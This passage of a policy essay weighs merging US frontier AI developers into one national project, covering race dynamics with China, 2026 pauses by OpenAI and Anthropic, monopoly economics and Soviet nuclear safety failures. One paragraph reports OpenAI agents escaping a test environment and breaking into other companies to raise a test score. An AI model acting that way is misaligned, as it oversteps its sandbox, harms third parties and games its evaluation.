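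No government has merged its frontier developers, so the guess is untested. China has a reason to copy the idea. It has dozens of developers sharing fewer advanced chips, so pooling might help it more than it would help the United States. But Chinese developers already have strong commercial reasons to hurry, which limits how much a government could speed them up.

More alarmingly, China might attack the project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for a national race to superintelligence also count against one. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If so, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence. Deterrence would no longer protect China, because superintelligence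 might let the United States destroy or disable China's nuclear weapons before China could use them.

China would then have a reason to strike data centres or chip factories before the project finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman think it might prefer the terrible risk of war, which it could hope to keep limited, to permanent defeat. They think a country can race without provoking such an attack only if its rivals don't know what superintelligence could do, don't know about the project, or are confident that they can still win. The first condition contradicts the argument's own assumptions, and the second is unlikely because a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The third requires a close race, in which the United States has little time to pause.

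If they are right, the 15-month lead in the table is also the most likely to provoke an attack on the project. But their argument depends on superintelligence arriving as a sudden jump in military power. If capabilities improve gradually, other countries can keep up well enough to protect themselves. Someone who expects gradual improvement has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to think the United States must win.

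Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should agree not to build superintelligence and check that nobody does. They expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That looks doubtful in 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude, a model it also sells to the public, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. A merged project with its own secure data centres might be easier to identify, but those sites would also be easier to target.

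### Whether a project built to win would stop

A lead only improves safety if someone is willing to use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if the government justifies the merger as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a longer lead than before. Officials who would oversee an American project already talk this way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

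A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used Anthropic to explain the arithmetic behind this attitude. If its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well when they develop it and a 60% chance when someone else does, then by their estimates stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20% chance of disaster is frightening. The leaders of a national project would compare themselves with the Chinese government, and would probably see a wider gap than Anthropic sees between itself and OpenAI. Merging the American companies into one project could therefore allow a longer pause but make the project's leaders less willing to take it.

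Racing could also continue inside the project, as Hadshar and Davidson mention in passing. The merged project would inherit three groups of researchers, each with its own models and methods. If managers gave most of the chips to whichever group was doing best, each group would have a reason to cut corners. This race should be easier to control than one between companies, because the same managers could tell all three groups to stop, and the group that finished last would not go out of business.

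### What the companies did in 2026

The case for a merger assumes that competitors find it hard to hold back, and in 2026 many leaders of the American AI race said that they do. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that the company would do so itself only if other frontier developers did too, under conditions that outsiders could verify. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* quotes the company's reason, which is that one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

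In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement acknowledging that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

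Amodei's September essay turned the idea into three steps. First, a company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. This would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but the head of Nvidia disagreed and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

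A company can easily promise to slow down if everyone else does. Two companies went further and held back some of their work without waiting for their rivals.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier development. It did not stop OpenAI from competing. By mid-September the company had released GPT-6 Astra, a major advance, and announced a mathematical proof by an even stronger unreleased model.

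Anthropic paused without an accident prompting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety-related projects.

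One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether this was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public pretence. The transfer of staff is also hard to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

### Why six weeks came to two or three days

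Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's 42-day delay in one training run sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the true figure still appears to be a very small fraction of 42 days.

The figure is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its researchers can keep testing new methods, improving existing models through later stages of training, and using those models to speed up their own work. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use what they learned in the meantime, so the delayed model may be better than the one it would have started in November.

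The same effect weakens a stronger measure that Amodei proposes, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They are still much longer than the delay from Anthropic's six-week postponement of a single run, because the waiting period applies to each new model.

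Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits on how well a pretrained model may predict text, which developers would not exceed until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other measures. One problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that models also improve through advances outside pretraining. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer capping the share of computing power that goes into capability research over making developers use older models for research. A cap slows research immediately, while requiring older models has more of its effect later. Ideally, they would combine the two.

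The months in the table above are therefore months without capability research. If the merged project only postponed its next big training run, it would use up little of its lead and gain little time before its models became dangerous.

For the same reason, Anthropic's delay is weak evidence of how much a competitor would give up for safety. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and it may be a substantial delay in getting the next product to customers. But if it set back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, the company lost little of its lead. The delay also gave Anthropic six more weeks to secure its systems before it has a more powerful model that could be stolen, and the 100 people who changed jobs may matter more than the date of the run.

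### How far competitors can go without a merger

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that competitors can pause briefly without a merger, a law or a promise from each other. Competition still limits how long they can pause. Neither company stopped all its capability research, and a company that did would probably lose its place to another American company within a few months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

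Merging the companies would remove the domestic part of that limit, and so would a rule that made them all slow down together. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a rule with essentially no further preparation. Neither policy would stop Chinese developers from catching up.

Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and use the time to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. The estimates above would give negotiators roughly half a year. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

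## Judging whether a monopolist would spend its slack on safety

In the middle case above, the merged project could stop for about five months before Chinese developers caught up. Its managers could use that time for alignment research, or for new products, internal politics or an easier working life. Economists have argued since the 1930s about what firms do with this kind of slack. Their theories are mostly about prices and costs, so they need some adapting before they apply to a dangerous technology.

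### The quiet life

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) reprints the passage leading up to that remark. Hicks observed that a monopolist's profit often changes little near its maximum. Moving from a good level of output to the best one takes effort and worry for little extra money, so many monopolists won't bother.

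If a monopolist's managers prefer a quiet life and avoid effort, AI could become safer or more dangerous. They would be slow to train larger models, which helps safety, but they would also put off tedious or unpleasant safety work, such as retesting a model already in use or withdrawing a popular product because of a flaw.

Alchian and Kessel doubted that monopoly alone makes managers lazy. If a private monopoly is badly run, an investor can make money by buying it and running it better. Slack lasts when something, such as a legal cap, stops people from keeping the profits. Managers then choose lavish offices, agreeable colleagues and procedures that save them trouble, because doing so doesn't reduce their own income. A merged national project would fit this description well, since nobody could buy it and its managers could not keep its profits.

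This explanation leaves open what the managers value. People choose more of something when they have to give up less to get it, and a developer with no rival to fear gives up less by spending on safety. Managers who care about safety would therefore provide more of it than they could in a race. But the developer also gives up less by spending on ambitious capability research or comfortable offices. An assessor should therefore ask who would run the project and how they have treated safety in previous jobs.

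### Inefficiency without pressure

Economists in the 1950s estimated that monopoly pricing cost the United States less than 0.1% of its national income. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, thought the country lost much more because firms got less out of their people and machines than they could. "X-efficiency" was his name for how well a firm uses what it has.

Much of the evidence came from advisers whom the International Labour Organization sent to factories, mainly in Asia. They often cut the cost of a unit of output by more than 25% just by reorganising the work. When some advisers returned later, they found factories had gone back to their old methods. American copper mines were also slow to improve. Electric locomotives, which first appeared in the mid-1920s, could save them 67% of costs, but fewer than a third of the mines' locomotives were electric by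 1940. In a survey of 77 companies that did industrial research, two-thirds had been forced into it for defensive reasons.

A monopoly AI developer might similarly know how to test its models better but never do it. But in Leibenstein's theory, competition mostly pushes firms to cut costs, and safety testing is a cost. Rivals push each other towards better testing only if customers or regulators can see the difference. Leibenstein also admitted that the examples might not be typical, and few of them compare a monopolist with a competitor.

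Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes a "firestorm of criticism" of the theory, led by the economist George Stigler. One objection, which Alchian and Kessel had already raised in 1962, is that managers who take it easy are not being inefficient from their own point of view, because they are choosing comfort over money. That answer may satisfy economists, but if the managers of an AI project take it easy, other people bear much of the risk.

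### Replacing a product that already sells

Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current AI system, and a safer kind of system would earn $12 billion. Switching would add only $2 billion a year, because the new system would replace the monopolist's existing sales. A newcomer that took over the market with the safer system would gain the full $12 billion. If introducing the safer system costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the newcomer would do it. Economists call this Arrow's replacement effect.

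A monopolist's weak incentive to replace its own technology would matter if today's way of building AI turned out to be impossible to make safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all invested heavily in similar methods, and a merged project would have little commercial reason to abandon them. But it would also have less reason to build a more capable model, which would slow development. Both consequences would be smaller for a bloc monopoly, because a Chinese developer could release the replacement instead.

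### Which customers the monopolist listens to

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price has to keep its least keen customer, so it cares what that customer would pay for better quality. The economist Spence pointed out in 1975 that the price then doesn't reflect how much keener customers value quality, so the monopolist may supply too little quality or too much.

Suppose an AI developer has three possible customers, and serving them costs nothing:

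| Customer | Would pay for the current model | Would pay extra for a safer one |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 70 | 30 |
| Bank | 65 | 20 |
| Game studio | 60 | 4 |

The developer does best by charging 60 and selling to all three customers, which brings in 180. If it made the model safer, it could raise the price to 64 and bring in 192. It would not spend 20 on the improvement to earn an extra 12, even though its customers together value it at 54.

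Now suppose the hospital would pay nothing extra for the improvement, the bank 5 and the game studio 10. The developer could charge each of the three 70 and take in 210. It would spend 20 to earn an extra 30, although its customers value the improvement at only 15 in total.

The first case is probably closer to AI, because the customers who are nearly indifferent about buying a model are more likely to be casual users than hospitals. A developer can partly solve this by selling hospitals a version with stricter filters, but it can't easily align the underlying model for one customer and not for the rest. The example also leaves out people who buy nothing but would still suffer in a disaster. Neither a monopolist nor competing developers have a commercial reason to protect them.

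Price regulation can make the problem worse. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, cite Spence's further result that a monopoly with a regulated price supplies too little quality, because it pays for any improvement but can't charge more for it. Spence suggested that limiting the rate of return might work better when quality can vary. If a merged project earned a fixed return on everything it invested, it would have less reason to skimp on chips for safety testing.

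### The case for the monopolist

If one company's AI caused a disaster, customers and governments would probably turn against the whole industry. With three equal companies, the one at fault would bear only a third of the industry's loss, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it.

But a competitor that causes an accident can also lose customers to its rivals, while a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose the industry is worth 300 and an accident destroys 20% of that value. A monopolist loses 60. If three equal companies share the industry, the one that caused the accident loses 20 as its share of the damage, plus another 40 if half of its remaining customers leave for rivals. So in this example the monopolist has more to lose only if fewer than half would leave.

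For a smaller accident that destroys 5% of the industry's value, the competitor has more to lose than the monopolist if just 11% of its customers would leave. Once an accident destroys more than a third of the value, the monopolist has more to lose even if the competitor would lose every customer. Concern for reputation therefore favours competition for preventing everyday failures and monopoly for preventing disasters.

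Separate companies can also cooperate to protect a shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Wolak and Taylor credit it with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. But most utilities at the time sold power in their own territories at regulated prices, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies that tried the same approach would have to let direct competitors inspect them.

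### What a company cannot lose

The case for the monopolist weakens when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If three such companies merge, that limit rises to $30 billion, which is still less than a third of the expected damage.

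If an accident would kill everyone, liability gives a company no incentive to prevent it. The only private incentive left is its managers' wish to stay alive, which does not depend on how many companies there are.

Governments sometimes limit liability further. The Price-Anderson Act caps what the US nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. When *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) studied the Act's effect on safety, the Act required plants to maintain about $660 million in cover. The Fukushima accident in 2011 cost more than a hundred times as much. The Act also makes all reactor owners contribute when an accident at one plant exceeds its own insurance. AI companies could take on a similar duty without merging, which would give each a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

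In a national project, taxpayers would pay for most of the damage. Its managers might lose their jobs, but they would own no shares in it.

### Managers with less to fear

Nobody can yet study a monopoly AI developer, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study how managers behave when that threat weakens.

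Each law covered every company incorporated in the state, wherever its factories were. So Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the first had managers newly protected by the law. The data covered 1976 to 1995 and contained 224,188 observations, each of one factory in one year.

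Under protected managers, pay rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers. The chance that a company would close or sell a factory in a given year fell by about two percentage points from an average of 9%, and the chance that it would build or buy one fell by about two points from an average of 6%. Manufacturing operations did not grow, but administrative offices took on roughly 10% more staff. Productivity and the return on capital both fell.

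Managers protected from takeovers apparently avoided hard decisions, both about starting new projects and about shutting down old ones. An AI project with the same habits would train fewer new models and keep old ones in service despite known flaws. The study is limited as evidence about AI because it did not measure safety, and because managers who no longer fear a takeover may still fear competitors.

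Economists also suspect that managers are more cautious than shareholders would like, because one failure can end a manager's career. In a protected AI project, that caution might lead to more testing before a launch, but it might also make people reluctant to report mistakes afterward.

### When the government owns the plant

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities complied with two American environmental laws. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

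| Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | about 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | about 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | about 20% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to the incentives on each side. A public manager has to ask politicians for the money to comply, while a private one can often pass the cost on to customers. The regulator also has weaker threats against a public agency, because the people it is supposed to protect end up paying the fine, and it can hardly close the agency. Public agencies can also appeal to political allies. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative battles over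 the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

The gaps are modest, and some are uncertain. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public water utilities faced slightly less formal enforcement, but that difference was not significant either.

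The study is more about ownership than competition, since most private utilities are also local monopolies. Applied to the merger, it suggests that a privately owned monopoly might obey safety rules better than a government project would.

In the race models above that favour the merger, it cuts the chance of disaster by about a third, so complacency would have to raise the merged project's danger by about half to cancel that benefit. Konisky and Teodoro's largest gap is smaller, at 29%, but nobody knows whether missed water tests are any guide to the frequency of AI disasters.

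### Nuclear plants that had to compete

American utilities used to run nuclear reactors under regulated prices that largely covered their costs. After many states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to compete to sell their power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in several measures of safety at nuclear reactors that utilities sold with changes at the ones they kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors that were sold also generated more electricity. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down, so an owner who depends on selling electricity wants to prevent the faults that lead to shutdowns.

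This is good evidence that competition and safety can go together, but it applies only partly to AI. An AI developer has a similar incentive to fix faults that interrupt its service, but much less incentive to fix a fault that leaves the product working well until a disaster happens. No American reactor melted down in either group, so the study doesn't show which owners were better at preventing the worst accidents. The new owners also weren't racing to invent something first.

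The sales changed competition, but they also concentrated ownership. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, and some of the buyers acquired many more. Part of the improvement may have come from larger and more specialised operators, which would be a point in favour of merging AI developers.

Later research suggests that power plants can be managed well without private owners. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) reviews a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate companies with their own managers. The states still owned the plants, but forced outages fell by 25%. Outages measure reliability rather than safety, but the result suggests that a government could improve a national AI project by giving its managers more independence.

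Competition can also bring dangers. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the electricity industry created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances, and that safety regulation might have to change in response. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman noted that America's plants were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to pay for repairs that take years to earn back their cost.

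### How complacency shows from outside

Outsiders can check where a project's money goes, how often its managers exempt themselves from the rules and how long repairs take, although they can't measure how much the managers care about safety.

A falling safety budget is the simplest warning sign. Safety's share of computing power and senior staff is more informative than its total in dollars, which can rise every year even as that share shrinks. Inspectors should also ask what happened during any pause. A pause achieved little if, for example, the project stopped training for five months but gave its safety researchers no more chips than before.

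Counting waivers separately for each rule helps show whether managers still apply it. They may have a good reason to skip a required test once, perhaps because the test is broken. But if they skip the same test for three releases in a row, they have dropped the rule in practice.

One sign that deadlines for fixes are slipping is how long the oldest known flaws have gone unfixed. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the failure to resolve important safety issues among the nuclear industry's problems, along with the difficulty of retrofitting reactors already in operation. An AI project would be similarly tempted to leave a flaw in a model that millions of people use and fix it in the next one.

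Late paperwork may be the earliest sign that a monopolist is neglecting safety. The widest gap Konisky and Teodoro found was in testing and reporting, which depend almost entirely on management, whereas a health violation can result from a polluted river. Inspectors should also return after the initial attention fades, since some of the factories Leibenstein described went back to their old methods after the advisers left.

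All these signs can also appear in a company that is racing. A project that moved chips from safety to its next big training run is hurrying, while one that took them away for no particular use is probably complacent. A fall in reported incidents is also ambiguous, because less may be going wrong or fewer people may be reporting it.

After the merger, inspectors will have no other American frontier developer to compare the project with. The government should therefore record the safety budgets, waivers and repair times of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a baseline before it merges them.

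## Checking the record of the Soviet nuclear monopoly

Factories, water utilities and American power stations show how managers behave without much competition. Unlike them, the Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine Building had sole control of a technology that could poison a whole region. Despite its name, it made plutonium for the country's nuclear weapons and designed reactors for its power stations. One of its plants and one of its reactor designs caused the two worst nuclear accidents of the twentieth century.

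### The Mayak plutonium plant

The Mayak plant, in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The government built it between 1945 and 1948, in secret and in a great hurry, using more than 40,000 prisoners as laborers. The government's overriding aim was to catch up with the United States, and it gave little thought to waste.

From 1949 to 1956, Mayak put liquid waste into the Techa, a river that supplied dozens of villages with water for drinking and washing. The waste contained about 102 petabecquerels (PBq) of radioactivity. One petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second. From 1951 the plant also used Lake Karachay as an open-air store for waste that was too radioactive for its tanks. Over several decades the lake received about 4,400 PBq, at least three-quarters as much as Chernobyl later released. Most of it stayed in the lake, but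 in 1967 the wind blew contaminated dust from the lake bed over the surrounding area.

The explosion happened in an underground tank that held 70 to 80 tons of liquid radioactive waste. Such waste heats itself as it decays, so it needs constant cooling. The tank's cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The liquid slowly boiled away, leaving a dry residue of nitrate and acetate salts, which exploded on 29 September 1957 with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The explosion released about 740 PBq of radioactivity. Nine-tenths of this fell near the tank, and the wind carried the rest hundreds of kilometres to the north-east.

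The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people without telling them why. They moved the 969 residents of the three worst-hit villages within 17 days, but by then those residents had received an average of 520 millisieverts, about 250 years of natural background radiation. The 458 people of Russkaya Karabolka waited more than eight months and received 440 millisieverts. Almost 3,800 others waited between 11 and 22 months but received much less, about 40 millisieverts.

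Studies that followed villagers along the Techa attribute about 49 to 55 cancer deaths to radiation. Nearly all the waste in the river predated the explosion, so these deaths resulted mainly from routine dumping, and the estimate leaves out anyone harmed by the cloud. Nobody reported any immediate deaths from the explosion, and Soviet documents that became public from 1989 onward describe a less severe accident than the rumours did. Even so, popular accounts often add at least 200 deaths from radiation sickness after the explosion.

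An official commission blamed the plant's director and chief engineer for breaking the rules on storing waste, and the director lost his job. The public heard nothing about the accident. Mayak's city did not appear on maps, so the accident was eventually named after Kyshtym, the nearest known town. Zhores Medvedev, a scientist living in exile in Britain, wrote about it almost two decades later. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) describes him as one of the first qualified people to do so.

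### Why the emergency shutdown raised the power

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. The fullest account of its flaws is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its annexes include a 1991 report by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator.

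In a chain reaction, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Water in an RBMK reactor absorbs some of those neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. When more water boiled, the reaction could therefore speed up and boil still more. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, because the steam bubbles are "voids" in the water.

The control rods made this worse. Each rod had an upper section that absorbed neutrons and a lower section of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When an operator raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. An emergency shutdown from that position could go wrong as follows:

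1. The rods start to move down, and their graphite pushes the water out of the bottom of the core.
2. With less water there to absorb neutrons, the reaction at the bottom speeds up.
3. The absorbing sections enter at the top, but the core is so large that its top and bottom can behave almost like separate reactors. Slowing the reaction at the top does not immediately slow it at the bottom.
4. The extra heat turns more water into steam, and the power rises further.
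5. The absorbing sections arrive too late, because the rods need 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin", which expressed the braking power still in the core as an equivalent number of rods. According to calculations the commission cites, a shutdown with a margin of 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With 15 rods, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

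On the night of 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the power collapsed to about 30, and they could only bring it back to 200 by pulling out more control rods. A later calculation showed that their margin was about eight rods. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for excessive power went off three seconds later, and within six seconds after that, fuel channels had burst. Steam pressure then lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid.

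### Who knew about the flaw

The ministry's designers had known about both problems for years. The table gives the main warnings, most of them from the commission's report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | A fuel channel broke at the first RBMK, in Leningrad, and radioactivity escaped | The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission recommended a faster emergency shutdown system, which nobody built |
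| February 1977 | The chief designer proposed inserting short rods from below during a shutdown, to offset the rise in power | Most RBMK plants, including Chernobyl, did not do it |
| November and December 1983 | Startup tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor measured the rise | The teams in charge of the tests proposed several remedies, and none came before the accident |
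| December 1983 | The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wrote that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction | Nobody redesigned the rods or carried out the full analysis it asked for |
| February 1984 | The design institute told the plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely | The limit never entered the operating rules |

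Engineers had thus measured the effect in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded.

The 1984 letter helps to explain why so little happened. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that published a translation, credits it to Ignalina's operators, but the letterhead belongs to the design institute. The letter correctly says the power could rise when rods start from their highest position and the reaction is concentrated near the bottom of the core. But the measured effect was tiny. When 24 emergency rods moved together, they added at most 3% of the reactivity that makes a chain reaction run away. When all the rods dropped at once, including those already partly inserted, there was no rise. The letter calls the effect "a known phenomenon" and says decisions about it have already been made.

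A plant manager who read this could reasonably have concluded that the problem was being dealt with. Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of Chernobyl, was on the mailing list. The letter's main proposal was also poor. It would have let operators completely withdraw up to 150 of the 211 rods, as long as the rest were at least half a metre into the core. The commission calculated that this would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, when the existing rules required at least 15.

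The operators knew less than their director could have known. Their instructions described the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, but included no warning that the emergency shutdown might fail, or increase power, if the margin became too small. The operators also could not easily check the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

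Less than seven weeks after the accident, the authorities announced technical changes, including extra absorbers in the core, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a new upper stop that kept nearly all rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This speed suggests that the designers already understood much of what was wrong.

### What the international inquiry found

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA that the accident resulted from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. They did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group accepted most of this account but later revised its view in INSAG-7, which puts much more weight on the reactor's design.

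INSAG-7 especially criticises how the Soviet industry handled experience from its own plants. Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organisations that ran the plants did not exchange such information. After the 1983 tests, the designers told the plants about the rods, but nobody followed up.

Oversight was just as weak. The regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure for production. Until 1984 it was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors. The commission found that the design of Chernobyl's fourth reactor broke nine articles of the nuclear safety rules that applied when the government approved it. The rules required the designers to list any such violations and get permission for them. The designers listed none, and three state bodies still approved their safety report.

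The IAEA group thought that an independent technical review "would surely" have brought the flaws to light. It probably would have, but people inside the ministry already knew about them. Nobody outside the industry had both the knowledge to recognise the danger and the power to shut the reactors down.

### The operators' objections

INSAG-7 still calls the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test and was in the control room on the night of the accident, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995. He had gone to prison over the accident, so he had a strong interest in clearing himself.

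Dyatlov mainly argues that the emergency system caused the explosion. INSAG-7 says that the shutdown came just before the sharp rise in power and may have been decisive. To Dyatlov, this sounds as if the power was about to surge anyway. He says the staff pressed the button calmly because the work was finished. He also denies that they made the reactor unstable by letting the margin fall too low. By his figures, being seven rods below the permitted minimum added 0.14 percentage points to a void effect that was already 2.5% to 3%. He adds that operators had seen unexplained power alarms after earlier emergency shutdowns and assumed they were false.

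The commission's report supports him on several points. No rule prohibited running the reactor at 200 megawatts, and the procedures allowed the staff to switch off some of the protection systems that the Soviet experts had accused them of disabling. The commission's chairman, Nikolai Steinberg, also says that no emergency signals appeared until after the operator pressed the button.

But Dyatlov's defence is incomplete. The commission found that the staff had run the reactor below the minimum margin for hours on the day before the accident, and again that night. They also left the emergency core cooling system disconnected for about 11 hours, though this did not affect the accident. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping it. INSAG-7 says the way they had positioned the control rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even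 if the rods had been sound.

Both accounts accept that the designers had known about the problem with the rods for more than two years and had left them in every RBMK. For judging a monopoly, that matters more than how to divide the blame between designers and operators.

### Were there thirteen earlier accidents?

Critics of the Soviet system often claim that at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents happened before Chernobyl and were all kept secret. The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* quotes this claim from *Arsenals of Folly*, a 2007 book by the historian Richard Rhodes. The passage gives four examples but doesn't list all 13. It also wrongly says that Bryukhanov was promoted to run Chernobyl after an accident at the Balakovo plant in 1985. The design institute's letter was addressed to him as head of Chernobyl in February 1984.

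All four of Rhodes's examples appear in an earlier list in *Chernobyl Notebook* (1989) by Grigoriy Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl (not Zhores Medvedev). Five of the list's ten entries involve damage to fuel or an uncontrolled chain reaction, including the 1975 accident at Leningrad and the rupture of a fuel assembly at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. The other five are accidents elsewhere in the plant, such as fires in turbine halls and the burst of steam that killed 14 people at Balakovo. A shorter list in *Russian Life* (2006) names five accidents at power plants before Chernobyl. The evidence therefore supports a count of about ten serious accidents, half of them in the reactor core, better than a count of 13.

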